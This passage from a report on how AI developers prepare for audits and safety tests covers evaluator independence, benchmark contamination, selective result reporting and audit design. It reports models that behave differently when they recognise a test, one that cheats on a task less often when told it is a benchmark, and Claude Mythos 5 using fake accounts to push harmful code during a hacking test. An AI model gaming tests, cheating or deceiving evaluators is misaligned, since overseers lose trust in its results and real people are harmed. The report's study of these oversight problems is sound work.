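Independence had already been defined before the signing. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations, asks that evaluators who work inside AI companies keep full editorial control. It also asks that frontier companies not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, and that no payment depend on what it finds. Each company should use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. That would make auditor shopping harder, because a company would have to find several lenient evaluators instead of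 one.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models and should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

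Accenture is a harder case under the letter's conditions. In December 2025, the consultancy and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership to help big companies adopt Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, so it could easily pass a test of financial independence and still have other significant business with the company it evaluates. It can separate its evaluators from the colleagues who work on that business, but outsiders can't easily check how well the separation works.

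### Who sells preparation

The market for AI audit preparation looks much like the older one for quality and security certificates. Many of the same firms sell in both, including the readiness platforms and the certification bodies that offer pre-assessments.

Consultancies also carry out the internal audit that the standard requires. In *ISO 42001 Internal Audits*, URM promises to pass on its knowledge so that clients can eventually run their AI management system without a consultant. If it does, this is remediation. The page also quotes a client who thanks URM's auditor for a first-stage security audit "with zero findings noted". Auditors mostly review documents at that stage, so a company could get the same result by fixing its practices or by tidying its files, and the client doesn't say which it did.

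Buyers of these services are often small, as they were in the Asian survey of ISO 9001. A young AI supplier with nine engineers that is trying to win a hospital contract is unlikely to employ anyone who has written a statement of applicability. This inexperience makes help more valuable to the supplier, but it also means that an auditor who reads polished documents may be learning mainly about the consultant.

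The big accounting firms, at the other end of the market, sell both advice and assurance. EY sells consulting and audits, and it advised company directors on the accord in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). One of the four authors is a partner in risk consulting. There is nothing improper about this. Accountants' independence rules limit what a firm may do for a company whose controls it also examines, but they don't prevent it from advising one developer and auditing another.

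It is difficult to keep auditors independent when there are so few clients and so few firms. Suppose four large firms are capable of auditing a frontier developer. If the developer hires two of them to help design its controls and a third to install its software, only the fourth has no existing conflict of interest. The developer may have had good reasons for each contract and never thought about the audit, but it now has only one choice of auditor, and that firm will know it has no competitors for the job. The firm could be more willing to criticize the developer, because it can't easily be replaced. Or it could be more lenient, because it hopes for a consulting contract of its own.

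### Developers who know more than their auditors

A frontier developer can do most of its audit preparation with its own staff and won't need a consultant to explain what an auditor is likely to ask. It employs the people who built the model and can afford lawyers and security specialists who write documents professionally.

In ordinary certification, the auditor usually knows more than the client about the standard and about how companies try to get around it. An auditor who has visited 80 small software firms has seen most of the ways to fake an incident log. An evaluator of frontier models has perhaps four or five companies to compare, each with its own methods, and learns much of what they know from the company under review. Evaluation methods are also unsettled, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster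 than the techniques for evaluating them.

METR's work in 2026 gives an idea of what such an evaluator gets to see. METR (2026) reviewed one section of the risk report that Anthropic published in February. The section covers the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* relied partly on evidence from Anthropic, including a version of the report with five passages that the public can't read, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

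METR could hardly have done the review without this material. It published both versions of the review, with an appendix explaining how they differed and how it had worked, and tried to mark where it relied on evidence that readers can't see. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated. Certification bodies give the public nothing comparable, so an outsider learns far more from METR's review than from a certificate.

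A developer prepares for a review whenever it answers an evaluator's question. Suppose an evaluator asks how often a monitoring system misses a dangerous action. An engineer can truthfully report a 2% miss rate on last month's test without mentioning that the test left out the tasks where monitoring is hardest. She may not think of this as an omission, because everyone on her team knows which tasks the test covers. To find out, the evaluator has to know enough to ask which tasks were included.

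Skill at preparing for audits resembles the gaming ability in Frankel and Kartik's model, which does less damage when observers know how much of it each company has. Ordinary suppliers can hire consultants who have this skill, while a frontier developer has plenty of it in-house, whether or not it wants to use it. Outsiders can safely assume that, so a well-argued safety report from a frontier developer should impress them less than the same report from a company with only a few engineers.

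Anthropic says its new arrangement with METR aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. An evaluator with an employee's access can read documents not written for evaluators, and might find the list of excluded tasks without asking for it. How much this narrows the gap will depend on practical details, such as whether the team can search internal messages or has to request them.

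Having few organizations to examine helps outsiders in one way, because they can study each one more closely. The accord has only six signatories, so a regulator could have several people work on each one all year. Nobody can examine thousands of AI vendors that closely, so a hospital has to rely on certificates and a few good questions.

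## Preparing an AI model for a safety test

Instead of relying on the supplier's well-prepared paperwork, the hospital could test the software directly by running 500 patient records through it and counting the invented medications in the letters. But a developer can prepare a model for a test, just as a company can coach an engineer for an interview. Some models also behave differently under test even when nobody has prepared them for it.

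### Training on the questions

The simplest way for a model to do well on a test is to have seen the answers. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to measure how well models fix faults in real software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a fault that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. A model completes a task if its fix passes automatic checks that it can't see. Developers quoted their scores when they released new models, but OpenAI stopped doing so in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

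The first is that models had learned some of the answers in training. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the programmers' original fix or exact details of the task description. Google's model could do this from only a task's identification number.

The second reason is that many of the checks were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Most of these tasks had checks that rejected correct fixes or tested for things that weren't in the task description.

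The two problems make each other worse. In one task, the checks require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shows that it recalled this parameter from the project's later release notes. An excellent programmer who had never read those notes would probably fail. The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks under review, but that is still about 82 of the full 500, so a model that had never seen the answers might struggle to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Near that ceiling, a higher score may mostly mean that the model has seen more of the test. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the independent evaluator Epoch AI, also marks the benchmark as flawed.

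This looks like an accident, because the projects are public, developers train on public code, and the models of three competing companies had the same problem. But a developer who trained on the tasks deliberately would get much the same result, and an outsider who saw only the score couldn't tell which had happened. If the hospital took its 500 records from a public collection, it couldn't know whether the model had already learned the right letters.

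### Training on similar questions

A developer that never sees a test's questions can still train a model on similar ones. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, did this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. The version trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of question, while the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The Arena data had limited benefit for other tasks.

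The improvement was real for people who make the kinds of requests Arena users make. It resembles schools shifting lessons towards tested material, and it misleads only people who take the score as a measure of something wider. If a developer trains a model to refuse thousands of requests for help with explosives, all in the blunt style that testers use, the model may refuse every such request in a safety test and still answer one that looks like chemistry homework.

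### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer can also submit many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena let a few companies do this privately. They counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories, which may not have known that private testing was possible.

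To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model without telling the Arena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily have been chance. A company that published only the higher score would have ranked four places higher by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, and some of that difference may have been real.

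The same method would work even better on a safety test with only two outcomes. Suppose each version of an unsound model has a 30% chance of passing, the same as the unsound firms in the earlier arithmetic. If the developer submits five versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. That is almost the 85% assumed for unsound firms that rehearse. The true figure would be lower, because versions of the same model share many faults and their results wouldn't be fully independent. As with rehearsal, the extra attempts mainly help unsound models.

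Meta's 27 submissions show that it meant to try many versions, but not that it meant to deceive anyone. The Arena allowed the submissions, and choosing between candidates is a normal part of developing a model. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on the same leaderboard. They disclose this, and the result with the identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

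### Testing one version and selling another

The version tested may also differ from the one customers get. Singh and colleagues note that a model on the Arena's public leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one people could use. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena score for its Llama 4 Maverick model, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released. Meta had mentioned this in its announcement, but the Arena's organisers said it should have made the difference clearer. Meta clearly chose to submit a special version, but it is harder to say whether it hoped readers would miss the note.

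Volkswagen did something similar with a single version. For several years it sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that could tell an official emissions test from ordinary driving. In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched a test, the emissions controls worked fully. On the road the software weakened them, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

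The laboratory measured the emissions of Volkswagen's cars accurately, and the cars it tested were the same as the ones in the showroom, but regulators learned almost nothing about what the cars emitted on the road. This was staging by the car itself, which did what staff would do during an audit. Because the test procedure was fixed, the car could easily detect a test from a few sensor readings. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, so the intent is not in doubt.

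### When a model recognises a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect tests, but an AI model may detect them without being programmed to. Its training data probably includes descriptions of safety tests, and tests often contain clues, such as a company with an implausible name or a file of passwords left where the model will find it. In this report, test recognition means that a model behaves differently because it infers from such clues that it is being tested. Researchers usually use the term "evaluation awareness", which also covers models that make the inference but don't change their behaviour.

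Frontier models have become better at noticing tests as their general abilities have grown (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). Constantin describes research that found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, 2026).

Noticing a test does no harm if the model then does what it would have done anyway. cheema complains that Anthropic says much more about how often its models notice tests than about how noticing affects what they do. Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its own audits with tools that read a model's internal activity. The review linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures don't show whether the choices were better or worse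 than they would otherwise have been.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect in one task that offers an obvious way to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, so the size of the drop may not be typical.

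If a regulator had allowed cheating in at most 10% of attempts, Fable 5.2 would have passed with the extra line and failed badly without it. That pass would have misled the regulator just as much whether or not Anthropic had coached the model for the test.

Other evidence suggests that what a model thinks a test measures matters more than whether it knows it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide what to do. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its results substantially, and naming the wrong objective moved them in the opposite direction from naming the right one. This may help explain peralice's result,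 because a line about measuring "agent behaviour" reveals part of the objective.

All six models did worse in Hsu and Arnesen's tests than in comparable real use. The gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. A safety test can therefore make a model look worse than it is, much as an unfamiliar answer sheet made young children look less able than they were.

A model can also do real damage because it wrongly thinks it is in a test. In July 2026, during a hacking test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve harmful code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that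 in simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The model's stated belief that it was in a test may therefore have been partly an excuse, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model reasons that nothing is real.

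Once regulators knew about Volkswagen's software, they could at least assume that its cars were dirtier on the road than in the laboratory. No similar assumption holds for AI models, because recognising a test can make their results better or worse. Test recognition also makes progress hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training, which would be remediation, or from recognising the test, which would be closer to staging.

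### Secret questions and close variants

When models have already seen a test's questions, evaluators usually write new ones. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) gives an early, simple example. The researchers first gave two models a mathematics exam that the models might have seen in training. They then gave them the 2024 exam, which had appeared online in May 2024, seven months after the models' training data ended. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately. It also recommends another public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found some contamination, but much less.

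Secret questions don't stay secret for long if the model runs on its developer's computers, because the tester has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues point out that companies hosting their own models receive every question Arena users put to those models. A company that enters many private versions gets more material to train on, as well as more chances at a lucky score. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions. The tester could also run the model on its own machines, but a frontier developer may refuse for fear that the model will be stolen.

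Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. Anyone can look up the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it is public, but when a supplier fails a secret test, outsiders can't tell whether the model or the question was bad.

Testers can also ask the same thing in several ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, presents 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Only about a fifth of the questions are public. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. But when a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly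 on every try, the average fell to 85.8%.

That fall doesn't measure how much the models had prepared. If passing a family takes 16 correct answers and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, independently, it will pass only 61% of families. The actual figure was much higher because mistakes cluster in certain families. Consistency matters to a hospital that sends thousands of letters, whatever causes the mistakes. A model that has memorised one question also tends to fail its variants.

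To find out whether a model has memorised a question, a tester needs a variant that is new but no harder. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on a graduate economics exam, and accuracy fell from 55% to 44% when the problems contained a red herring. A student who had never seen the exam might also do worse on those versions, so the drop doesn't show that the models had memorised the originals. The hospital could instead change a patient's name, the order of the drugs and the abbreviation for a dose, then check whether the letter is still correct. The AIUC-1 testers, who repeat their attacks every quarter, could likewise replace the false relative with a false pharmacist.

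A developer can train on variants too. But a model that has learned to handle every abbreviation the hospital might try has more or less learned to read abbreviations, which is what the hospital wanted. Variants therefore push preparation towards remediation, but they do little to prevent test recognition, because a new question can look as much like a test as an old one.

### Testing the version in use and watching it afterwards

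The hospital can avoid testing a specially prepared version by buying an ordinary account and running its records through it, much as the West Virginia researchers drove ordinary cars. The result holds until the supplier changes the model. The contract could require the supplier to announce each new version so that the hospital can test it the same way before doctors start using it.

After that, a pharmacist could check 50 real letters a week against the patients' records. The model can't detect this test as long as nothing distinguishes the letters she will read from the rest. This is probably the best evidence the hospital can get about common errors, but it is much weaker for rare ones. If one letter in 100,000 contains a fatal mistake, a pharmacist who checks 2,600 letters a year will take about 38 years on average to find one, and by then other patients will have received such letters.

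A single failure by a frontier model might be enough to cause the worst harm, so developers use automatic monitors, often other AI models, to try to stop an agent before it does damage. AISI's tests of models before release indicate that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents as parts of one system, which makes sense if each can fail. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also combines fixed tests, monitoring in training and use, and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

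### Whether testing makes up for auditing paperwork

Testing fixes the biggest weakness of a management-system audit. A count of invented medications would reveal the problem that the diligent review board missed, and coaching the board's members would not change that count.

A test result doesn't show how the developer obtained it. A hospital buying the model would need to know what the developer trained it on, how many versions the developer tried, and whether the version that passed is the one on sale. To find out, someone has to read the developer's records and interview its engineers, and the developer can prepare for this as it would for any other audit. An auditor who finds a log of 27 test runs will interpret the best score very differently from a customer who sees only that score.

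The tests themselves also need to be checked. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out a plan for its staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI, reviewing how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between tests and real use. Knowing the size of that gap would help outsiders decide how far to trust a pass, but they can't calculate it themselves because only the developer has the records of real use.

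## Audit designs that are harder to prepare for

Outsiders can't see a developer's records of real use, but regulators and large customers have some say over which auditors see them, who pays those auditors, when they visit and what becomes public afterwards. Each of these choices makes only some kinds of preparation harder.

### Taking the choice of auditor away from the client

The best evidence on payment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

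The existing audit scheme had strict written rules. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor made three visits of about a day each, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and air, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification, and no audit firm could stay with a plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that filed no report risked losing its water and electricity.

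Plants chose and paid their own auditors, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors evidently reported some readings they had not taken. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and only skimmed them.

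Duflo and colleagues put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under a system with four changes:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor by lottery, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back to the plants unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew the odds of such a "backcheck".
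- In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely put a reading below the legal limit. Many false readings were only just below it, presumably because a very low reading would have looked suspicious. The four changes made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Under the old system, reported pollution was on average 0.30 standard deviations lower than in the backchecks. The changes raised reported pollution by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, or 50% to 70% of that gap.

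Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut the most. These results come from a separate survey about six months after the last audits, so the plants are unlikely to have cleaned up only for the auditor's visit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully about plants that could not dismiss them than about plants that could. The Canadian auditors whom Dogui interviewed defended client payment by citing their code of ethics and contractual duties. The Gujarati auditors also had rules and penalties, but their accuracy seems to have depended mostly on who paid them and whether anyone checked their work.

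Plants could still stage their audits, because auditors under both systems arranged their visits in advance. A plant could run its filters on the day of the audit and switch them off afterwards, so some of the "false" readings may have been accurate. A backcheck a week later can reveal a gap between the two readings, but not whether the auditor lied or the plant staged the audit. Duflo and colleagues expected staging to be more common, if anything, where auditors were honest. If so, the changes improved auditors' honesty by more than the estimates suggest.

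The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Some weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. The researchers explain why one change alone might fail. An auditor chosen by lottery can still take a bribe if nobody repeats its readings. If backchecks exist but plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. And if the fee doesn't cover the laboratory work, even an independent auditor may guess the readings. A government that copied only the lottery, which costs almost nothing, could easily get less improvement than it hoped for.

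For the hospital's supplier, this design would rule out auditor shopping and make fabrication riskier. It would do little against rehearsal, since a supplier can coach its staff for any auditor. It is also expensive, as the fee in Gujarat was nearly twice the market price, not counting the cost of repeating a fifth of the readings. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. In 2002, three former chairmen of the American securities regulator recommended requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt even this more limited reform.

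Two features of the Gujarat experiment would be hard to reproduce for frontier AI. The first is the supply of auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms took part in the first year, but if there were only four firms and three had conflicts of interest, a lottery would have only one firm to choose from. The second is that anyone with the right equipment can measure waste water again. Someone could recount invented medications in the same way, but two careful evaluators might disagree about whether a model is likely to evade human control, even if neither was lenient.

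### Arriving without notice

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, inspects them without announcing the date. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, used these visits to study whether patients fare differently during inspections. They compared older patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

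Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death in 830 admissions. It was larger at major teaching hospitals, where the rates were 5.93% for patients admitted during an inspection and 6.41% for the others.

The hospitals didn't know which week the inspectors would come, so they could hardly have prepared for it, and the staff must have changed something after the inspectors arrived. The study doesn't show what they changed, though they might simply have paid closer attention. Surprise visits therefore prevent last-minute paperwork, but they don't stop people from behaving differently once they know an inspector is there. The study also can't show whether inspectors find more faults when they come unannounced, because all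 of these visits were unannounced.

For *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017), Ehlers and colleagues randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. Inspectors rated each hospital on 113 indicators drawn from the national accreditation standards. They did not find significantly more faults in the unannounced inspections.

One explanation is that Danish hospitals met the standards to about the same degree whether or not they expected a visit. Another is that the indicators covered things that a few weeks' notice can't change much, such as whether a hospital has a working procedure for handing over patients. The trial was also small enough to miss a moderate difference, and every hospital had agreed to take part, so no inspection can have been a complete surprise.

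The two results are compatible. Barnett and colleagues counted deaths, which hospitals could not make look better for an inspector, while Ehlers and colleagues counted faults that inspectors noticed. A hospital could get the same ratings with or without notice and still treat patients slightly better while inspectors are there. If so, getting evidence from days without a visit matters more than changing the date of the visit. The backchecks in Gujarat revealed more than an ordinary surprise inspection because the second visitor repeated a particular measurement, so the regulator could compare the two numbers.

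Surprise checks are easy when the evidence is digital. An auditor can write to the supplier on a Tuesday morning and ask for all of Monday's incident records by noon. Surprise visits are harder, because the person who understands the risk assessment may be on leave, and a frontier developer has good reasons not to admit strangers straight away. If the company takes three days to arrange a visitor's pass, it also has three days to prepare.

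### How much an auditor takes on trust

Even an unannounced audit depends on the company if the auditor sees only what the company hands over. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell outsiders how much an audit depends on the company. At higher levels, auditors take less on trust and examine more of the company.

Suppose a company claims that a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. It might test the filter and read the company's account of how it works, but would have to trust that the account was complete and that the same filter ran in every product. At level 2, the auditor needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at risks across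 the company. It might check deployment records itself and ask about models that only employees use. At level 3, the auditor leaves fewer assumptions untested and comes closer to covering all the relevant systems, processes and risks. At level 4, it can rule out any deception by the company that would affect the conclusion.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 the peak of current practice. Most outside assessments then relied on public information and on products that anyone could use. Developers that allowed more access did so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely saw. These developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Even a very skilled auditor has to take a lot on trust under such terms. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal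 for the leading companies.

They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. To rule out deception, an auditor has to know that the records it has seen are genuine and that no others exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates how hard that is. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for cases in which Claude reached real systems, and in July it disclosed three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further case as severe.

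Nothing suggests that Anthropic had been hiding the fourth case. But if a company can miss some of its own records when it is looking for them, an auditor will struggle to prove that a company with something to hide has handed over everything. Preparation also helped here. Anthropic found the gap because it was collecting raw records for an outsider, and might have missed it if METR had only wanted a summary.

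Security is another obstacle to the higher levels, because an evaluator who can see everything is an attractive target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the company can't share. The second method requires the auditor to trust the summaries, which is a problem if the developer's own model writes them.

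Deep access mainly makes it harder to rehearse or select favourable evidence, because the evaluator can read documents that nobody wrote for an audit. Anthropic has since given outside evaluators deeper access than most earlier arrangements did. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices. It also mentions a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, that access isn't enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

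Close contact can make evaluators less independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

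Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, because Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank can't remove its government supervisor. The social ties between METR and Anthropic are a reason to discount METR's favourable judgements, but they make its critical ones more credible, since few people like criticising their friends' work in public.

### Proposals for auditors and their findings

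Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in both directions. The two-year interval in ISO's rules keeps consultants from auditing their recent clients. A rule for auditors who leave to join developers would also cover an evaluator who avoids displeasing a developer because they hope to work there soon. But so few people understand frontier models well that long waiting periods could exclude much of the talent the field needs.

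Under another proposal, an audit finding would state the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. A finding about the hospital's software might hold only while the supplier uses the same model and the software can't change a prescription. This would stop a company from replacing the audited model and still displaying the result. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance, do another review after a major release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically.

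The company usually knows first that something has changed, and it may avoid expiry by describing a new model as a minor update. Expiry could also discourage improvements if a supplier puts off fixing the abbreviations to avoid another audit.

METR (2026) likewise prefers periodic assessments of a company to a single assessment of each model at release. If audits are tied to releases, the developer knows exactly when it has to be ready, and the audit comes too late to catch problems with models that the developer's employees have already been using for months.

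Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose the measures and criteria, rather than only checking the company's approach. In the earlier example of the monitoring system that missed 2% of dangerous actions, the developer had left out the hardest tasks. An auditor who chose the tasks would have included some of them. But two auditors may choose differently, which would make their results hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues try to limit this problem with a standardised process that still lets auditors adapt their methods.

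Finally, they propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw a poor auditor's accreditation. Gujarat's regulator already had a similar power, but it achieved little while nobody repeated the auditors' readings. An overseer that only read auditors' files would probably do no better, so the nonprofit would need the money and access to redo some of the work.

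Many of the people behind these proposals work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, including METR and AIUC, and would gain if audits became more common. Self-interest is less likely to explain the proposal for an overseer, since an auditor has little to gain from having its own work checked.

### Giving reasons instead of a grade

Outsiders can learn very little from a thorough audit if they see only the word "pass". METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what a reasoned opinion adds. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was true, so Anthropic would have passed on a pass-or-fail scale.

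However, they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing non-public examples, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

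An insurer who knew only that Anthropic had passed might cover its next model on the same terms, but one who read the reasons would be more careful, because a more capable model could lack what made the July models safe. The reasons also reduce what a developer can gain from writing a persuasive report, since the reviewers accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it.

METR had separated the two questions in its review of Anthropic's February report as well. Based only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic, but other evidence persuaded it that the conclusion was right. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A pass-or-fail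 verdict would not have conveyed both findings.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so Anthropic had chosen all the evidence they saw. They called their work relatively lightweight. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also drawn on other internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. Readers could tell that the later review did not go deeper only because METR described its access each time.

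Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Still, a right of veto affects how outsiders should read even a review that appears uncensored, because a company could block the worst reviews and let only the more favourable ones be published, just as a leaderboard score can be the best of 27 attempts. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that under the arrangement announced in October, METR can publish its conclusions without a veto.

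Anthropic can still require redactions. It says some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see that information and share their reasoned conclusions. METR had deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

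Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement where the evidence was hardest to interpret. Deeper access may make this problem worse, because an evaluator who sees more secrets can publish a smaller share of what it knows. METR's table at least shows readers where the gaps are, so they can discount conclusions that depend on the missing information.

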